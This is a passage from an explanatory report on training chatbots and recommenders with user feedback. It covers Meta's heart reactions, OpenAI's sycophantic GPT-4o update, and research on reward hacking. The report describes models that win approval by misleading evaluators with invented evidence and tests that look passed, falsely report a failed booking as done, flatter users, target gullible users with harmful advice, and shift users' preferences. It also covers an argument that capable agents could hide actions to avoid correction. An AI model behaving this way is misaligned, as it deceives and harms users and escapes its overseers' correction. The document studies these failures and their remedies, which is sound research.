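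Google ran the live experiment for over a month. The reinforcement learner was one of several components that nominated candidates, and a separate model made the final ranking. The new reward had these effects compared with training the same component on engagement alone.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Engagement predicted to be satisfying | +0.23% |
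| Engagement predicted to be unsatisfying | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The predictions in the third and fourth rows came from a different model than the one in the reward, so they are a better check than scoring a system with its own reward model. Likes, dislikes and dismissals were not inputs to the reward model either, and all three moved in the right direction. The effects are small, as one would expect from changing one component among several. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports the same figures.

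Both versions of the component used REINFORCE, so the experiment measures the benefit of the new reward, not of reinforcement learning. A supervised ranker trained on the same predicted answers might have done as well. The researchers would have had to compare REINFORCE with a supervised ranker, using the same reward for both, to find out whether planning over several recommendations makes people more satisfied.

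### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models face a similar shortage of ratings and have mostly filled it by paying people to judge. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to watch pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and to say which clip was better. In one demonstration, about 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Developers later applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to chatbots. A reward model $r(x,y)$ gives a score to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training fits the scores to the raters' choices with the formula

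$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers } y \text{ to } y')=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for survey answers. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the comparisons a proxy signal, which developers use because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer.

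Raters' judgments are also a proxy for user satisfaction, since raters judge answers to other people's questions, typically by the company's written guidelines. For example, a rater may only judge whether a suggested code fix looks right, without running it as the programmer would to find out whether it works.

Comparisons also carry less information than ratings in another respect, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Answers that score 2 and 1 lead to the same prediction as answers that score −5 and −6. The data can therefore show that one answer is better, but not whether either would have satisfied the user. This does not matter when the chatbot only has to choose among answers to one prompt, but it would matter if the developer wanted to add up satisfaction over a conversation, because the total depends on the level of each score.

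A single reward model also treats disagreement between people as noise. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* points out that this assumes everyone has the same preferences, and proposes writing a short summary of each user's preferences. Raters do have advantages over users. They can take time to check facts and can mark down a dangerous answer that the user would have welcomed.

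### Training a chatbot on users' own reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, replaced part of this paid judgement with reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a reply to attach a heart, which the researchers call a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly associated with users still being active in their second week, after controlling for how much they had used the chatbot on the first day. Survey questions can be chosen in the same way, by how well they predict return visits.

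A language model with 8 billion parameters was trained to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples with up to ten turns of conversation each. The share of replies with hearts was raised from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. A heart is a user's report on their own conversation, so training on it is direct optimization. But the model treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who were pleased presumably read the answer and left no heart.

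The researchers first checked the model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tested that version on users. This is a good result for a forecasting tool, but Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to attract hearts, so the correlation does not establish that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is optimized for it.

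They then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. In all three, the reward gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model, fitted to expert raters' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety model. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the training procedure generated four replies, used a reward model to select one, and adjusted the chatbot towards it. Meta tested the three versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each.

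The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. If the starting rate was one in 1,000 replies, the larger gain is about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. A million replies would then yield about 1,000 hearts at baseline, 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher. With those counts, the larger gain is about six times its standard error, but the smaller is only about twice, and less if the same users gave several hearts each.

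The researchers read the replies and found that the clearest change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Hearts had always been common in emotional conversations, and people rarely give one to a correct tax calculation, even when they find it useful. Han and colleagues accept that the reward model mainly captures positive tone and should not be the only basis for release decisions.

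Both versions trained on hearts scored lower than the baseline on safety, by similar amounts. Helpfulness fell slightly with the lower weight and further with the higher one. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the gain of up to 28%. The conflict with safety arises partly because users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request, even when it should. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

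The version with the higher weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often attach a heart when they say goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The design encouraged this by applying reinforcement learning to single replies rather than whole conversations. Suppose a goodbye has a 0.3% chance of getting a heart, while an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance but leads to five more ordinary replies. If each reply is rewarded separately, the goodbye has three times the expected reward of an ordinary reply. Over the whole conversation, though, the six ordinary replies would get twice as many hearts on average as the goodbye. Meta's live test also counted hearts per message, so early goodbyes may account for some of the 28%.

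Adding up the hearts over a conversation would remove the chatbot's reason to say goodbye but would reward it for prolonging the conversation. A single rating of the whole conversation, like the one Ultes and colleagues collected after each call, avoids both problems. However, it makes credit assignment harder, because there is only one number to guide every reply.

Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next, such as a complaint or a request for clarification. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether a model learns more from their content than from only knowing whether they were positive or negative. The content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A thumbs-up is easier to use because it needs no interpretation. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up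 and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

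## How systems learn to win approval without serving the user

Users liked the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot and the flattery from GPT-4o for reasons that had little to do with how well the chatbots served them. A system can win approval without serving users because they misjudge what they received, because the system changes what they want, or because it finds the users who are easiest to influence and treats them differently. All three are cases of Goodhart's law, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

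Whether a user's misjudgment of an answer counts as false satisfaction depends on where we take the experience to end. Someone whose chatbot falsely reports that it has booked a flight is happy until they reach the airport. If the experience is only the chat, $U$ was high and the rating was accurate. It makes more sense to include the airport, because the user started the chat to get a flight. In that case $U$ was low, and the user gave a high rating because they didn't yet know the flight hadn't been booked.

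### Answers that look right

In Arbital's *The steering problem*, Christiano imagines asking a capable AI to run an academic conference and maximize the organizers' satisfaction. He objects that "we'll get what we measure". A thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one would lead the AI to optimize superficial things. If attendees fill in a form at the closing dinner, for example, the AI has a reason to spend the budget on the dinner. Many attendees came to find collaborators, and they won't know for months whether they succeeded.

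Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in language models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, then paid people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

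For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated evaluators' judgements of answers and arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and pick the better of two replies, a choice close to reported satisfaction. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how evaluators checked code.

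| | Reading, evaluators' judgements | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first column, judges choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

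Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance because it started by defending one answer and finished with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, its quotations selective and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied on their own small tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

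Judges spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. But the study covers only two tasks, and its judges worked under time pressure on questions that were not their own.

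### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Users can also overrate an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

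OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added users' thumbs ratings to this mixture. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users can favour agreeable answers. Other changes, such as to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls this an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

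Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it based on that result. But the trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that wins approval by flattery will do well on all of these. The trial therefore had the same flaw as the reward and could not expose it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

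GPT-4o was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

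The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of a chatbot. The table shows the effect of flattery on average ratings.

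| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore make the chatbot more flattering. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so they don't depend on a few vulnerable people. The first experiment is better evidence of misjudgement because the forum had already found the person at fault. In the second, nobody else judged the conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Both experiments measured intentions rather than later behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published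 in *Science*, reports the same general result from three experiments with 2,405 participants.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements from the chatbot, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is only a correlation, and people may give higher ratings in personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users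 may want to defer to a chatbot.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A system can also get better ratings by changing the person who gives them. Suppose a recommender turns someone with mild political views into an enthusiast for a faction that has plenty of videos to recommend. The viewer now enjoys the feed more. A survey would record a real increase in satisfaction, so better surveys can't correct the problem. The designer has to decide whether the viewer's old or new preferences should count.

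Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences $u_t$ and an item $x_t$ as directions, and the item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is highest when the directions match. Users' choices follow the Boltzmann rationality described earlier, so the probability that they pick item $x$ from a list is proportional to the item's share of the list times $e^{\beta\,u_t^\top x}$. Users' preferences also drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer, because such preferences are easier to satisfy.

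The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 in one region of preferences and 4 in another. If one item has a value of 1 and another a value of 0, a user with $\beta=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, while a user with $\beta=4$ picks it 98% of the time. More predictable users are easier to please, so a recommender that plans ahead gains by shifting users' preferences towards the second region.

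In the simulation, reinforcement learning did gather users in one region, far from where they had started. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, had a weaker effect in the same direction. To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues judged each chosen item by three sets of preferences and trained the recommender to maximize the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\big(u_t^\top x_t+u_0^\top x_t+(u_t^{\text{random}})^\top x_t\big)\right]$$

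Here $u_t$ is what the user wants now, $u_0$ is what the user wanted at the start, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is what the user would have wanted after seeing random recommendations. The table gives the average total for each part over a simulated user's history.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted, current preferences only | Reinforcement learning, current preferences only | Reinforcement learning, full sum |
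|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the second recommender got nothing of value from what they chose, judged by the standards they started with. The third recommender did far better by this measure. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which the researchers describe as slight but a company would notice. Because the third recommender was trained on the sum of the three rows, its high scores in the last two show that the method can optimize those measures, but not that its users were better off.

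In practice, designers can't observe users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices. A recommender trained against this network still avoided the worst preference shifts. However, the network needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it underestimated how far the unpenalized recommender had shifted users' preferences.

Deciding which shifts are bad is harder. Someone who learns to love opera from a recommender may enjoy recordings that their earlier self would have found dull, and the penalty treats this change the same way as a slide into conspiracy theories. Using random recommendations as the standard allows some change, but a random feed also influences users, in ways that depend on what is in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues present both standards as cautious ways to identify shifts that are probably safe,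 and accept that they will penalize some harmless ones. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs on real platforms.

### Chatbots that single out easily influenced users

Unlike a recommender that shifts everyone's tastes, a chatbot that behaves badly with only a few people may not noticeably change the averages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Their method needs only a rating of each conversation, not a comparison between two replies, and they repeated it with new conversations after every update.

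In the first experiments, all users gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. One chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Another learned to agree with any political view, however extreme. The starting model had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

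The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable. In conversations that resembled therapy, these users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs, while the others disapproved. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions in the prompt. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention that these users were gullible.

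An invented example shows why training leads systems to win approval without serving the user. Suppose exploitable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging replies and 40% of honest ones, while other users give a thumbs-up to 10% of encouraging replies and 70% of honest ones.

| Policy | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the exploitable 2% | 70.4% |

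The selective policy has the highest rate, so a good enough learner will find it. The overall gain is only one percentage point, which a developer who looks at averages would see as a small, welcome improvement.

As one of two defences, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, those tests did not distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2% of users from the original.

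The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tested four versions of this filter, and filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. The booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets and relied more on dissuading people from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline cases to encourage harmful plans.

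The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would do so. They concede that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The study shows only that a chatbot will learn through training to identify users who reward bad behaviour, if they exist and their messages differ from other people's. Using paid raters is safer in this respect because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

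### Asking users again later

If people misjudge an answer because they don't yet know its consequences, the obvious remedy is to ask them later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but includes no experiment showing that this works.

The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' comparison, in which models trained on true correctness misled people less. A delayed rating can approximate true correctness if the user learns the truth before rating, as when a program crashes or a passenger turns out to have no ticket. Extra time alone is not enough. The evaluators whose judgements were used for the first reading reward had no time limit, yet the model trained on those judgements still became more misleading.

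Asking users to rate a conversation later would help in some cases but not others. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written. Many regretted it immediately and would have lowered their ratings. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them. Most of these users still believed the theories, so a later survey might have produced even higher ratings.

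Delayed feedback has the same weakness when a system changes its users' preferences, because users who answer later will judge the system by their changed preferences. It is also harder to collect and interpret. Fewer people will answer a survey about last month's conversation, and those who do may have had dozens of others since, which makes it harder to tell which conversation shaped their answers.

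### Combining signals and limiting change

Another remedy is to combine user ratings with signals that have different errors. OpenAI was already doing this, and its account suggests how sensitive the result can be to the weights. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

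$$\text{frank}=0.8-0.3w,\qquad\text{flattering}=0.6+0.3w$$

The frank reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below one third. Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.35 therefore changes which reply is preferred, although each signal still measures what it did before.

Combining signals also fails if they share an error. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the reply that carried more risk of distorting the user's beliefs or choices. Human raters like agreement too, so their judgements can't fully correct for the same preference in users. A test for sycophancy would complement user ratings better, because it would lower the scores of replies that those ratings overvalue.

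Developers can also limit how far the new policy may depart from a trusted one. The penalties on KL divergence and $\chi^2$ described earlier serve this purpose, but they differ greatly in how they treat a small minority of users. Suppose the trusted chatbot encourages a harmful plan in 0.1% of its replies. The new one does so in 90% of its replies to 2% of users and is unchanged for the rest. For the affected users the KL divergence is

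$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.999}\approx5.9$$

which averages to only 0.12 over all users. Generating two replies for everyone and keeping the better one gives about 0.19, so a limit loose enough to permit that harmless improvement would permit the targeting too. The $\chi^2$ divergence is about 16 for the targeting and 0.33 for the choice between two replies. It is so much larger because it squares the ratio between new and old probabilities, and here a very rare reply has become the usual one. This suggests that $\chi^2$ is the better safeguard against selective treatment, but Williams and colleagues tested filters and safety data rather than a penalty of this kind.

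Limiting how far a system can move from a trusted policy does not correct faults that policy already has. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were sycophantic to some degree, so a chatbot that stays close to one of them will keep much of its flattery. Such limits also differ from those Carroll and colleagues placed on shifts in users' preferences, because a slight change in a recommender's behaviour can alter users' tastes greatly over several years, and a large change can leave them unaffected.

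### User feedback that tunes the reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, propose giving user feedback a different role. In their preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they imagine agents that learn mostly from measurable events in the world instead of human judgements. If a user asks for help with fitness, the reward could depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the way the reward combines these measurements. They describe this as optimization at two levels, which can be written as

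$$\max_w\;\mathbb{E}[M\mid\pi_w],\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r_w(z_t)\right]$$

where $z_t$ stands for the measurements and $w$ for the adjustable numbers in the reward $r_w$. The agent maximizes $r_w$, and feedback changes $w$. Suppose the first version of the reward counts mainly steps, and the agent sends its user out for a walk at midnight. The user complains, the weight on steps falls, and the weight on sleep rises. A few complaints can correct thousands of decisions, which is attractive given how rarely people answer surveys.

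In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the proposal would fail with very capable agents. An agent that maximizes recorded steps could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it, or force its user to exercise. If the reward includes signs of happiness, the agent could pressure or alter people until they show those signs. He thinks every combination of such measurements can be maximized in some dangerous way, so using feedback to select among the combinations would leave only bad options.

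In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system that understood human distress would change course once its actions began to upset people, though he doesn't claim to have a full solution. Developers already correct faulty rewards this way, by watching what the agent does, switching it off if necessary and editing the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works for now, but he expects it to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

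Much of the disagreement concerns how capable the agent is compared with the people who correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating a proxy similarly holds only if the system changes things slowly between updates. A fitness app that inflates its step count will probably annoy its user long before it does serious harm. Byrnes supports the claim that every combination is dangerous with examples but no proof, and Silver and Sutton don't offer a reward that would be safe to maximize.

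Byrnes also considers rewards that cover only the next hour or so. These would remove much of the incentive for elaborate schemes, but also the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. The simulated recommenders show this trade-off on a small scale, since the short-sighted one changed people's preferences less but also earned less engagement.

The proposal has a weakness even with much less capable agents, because the upper level still maximizes $M$. A reward that makes the agent sound encouraging will get better feedback than one that makes it tell the user they are no fitter than last month. The models that misled judges and exploited simulated users had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters and needed no long-term plan.
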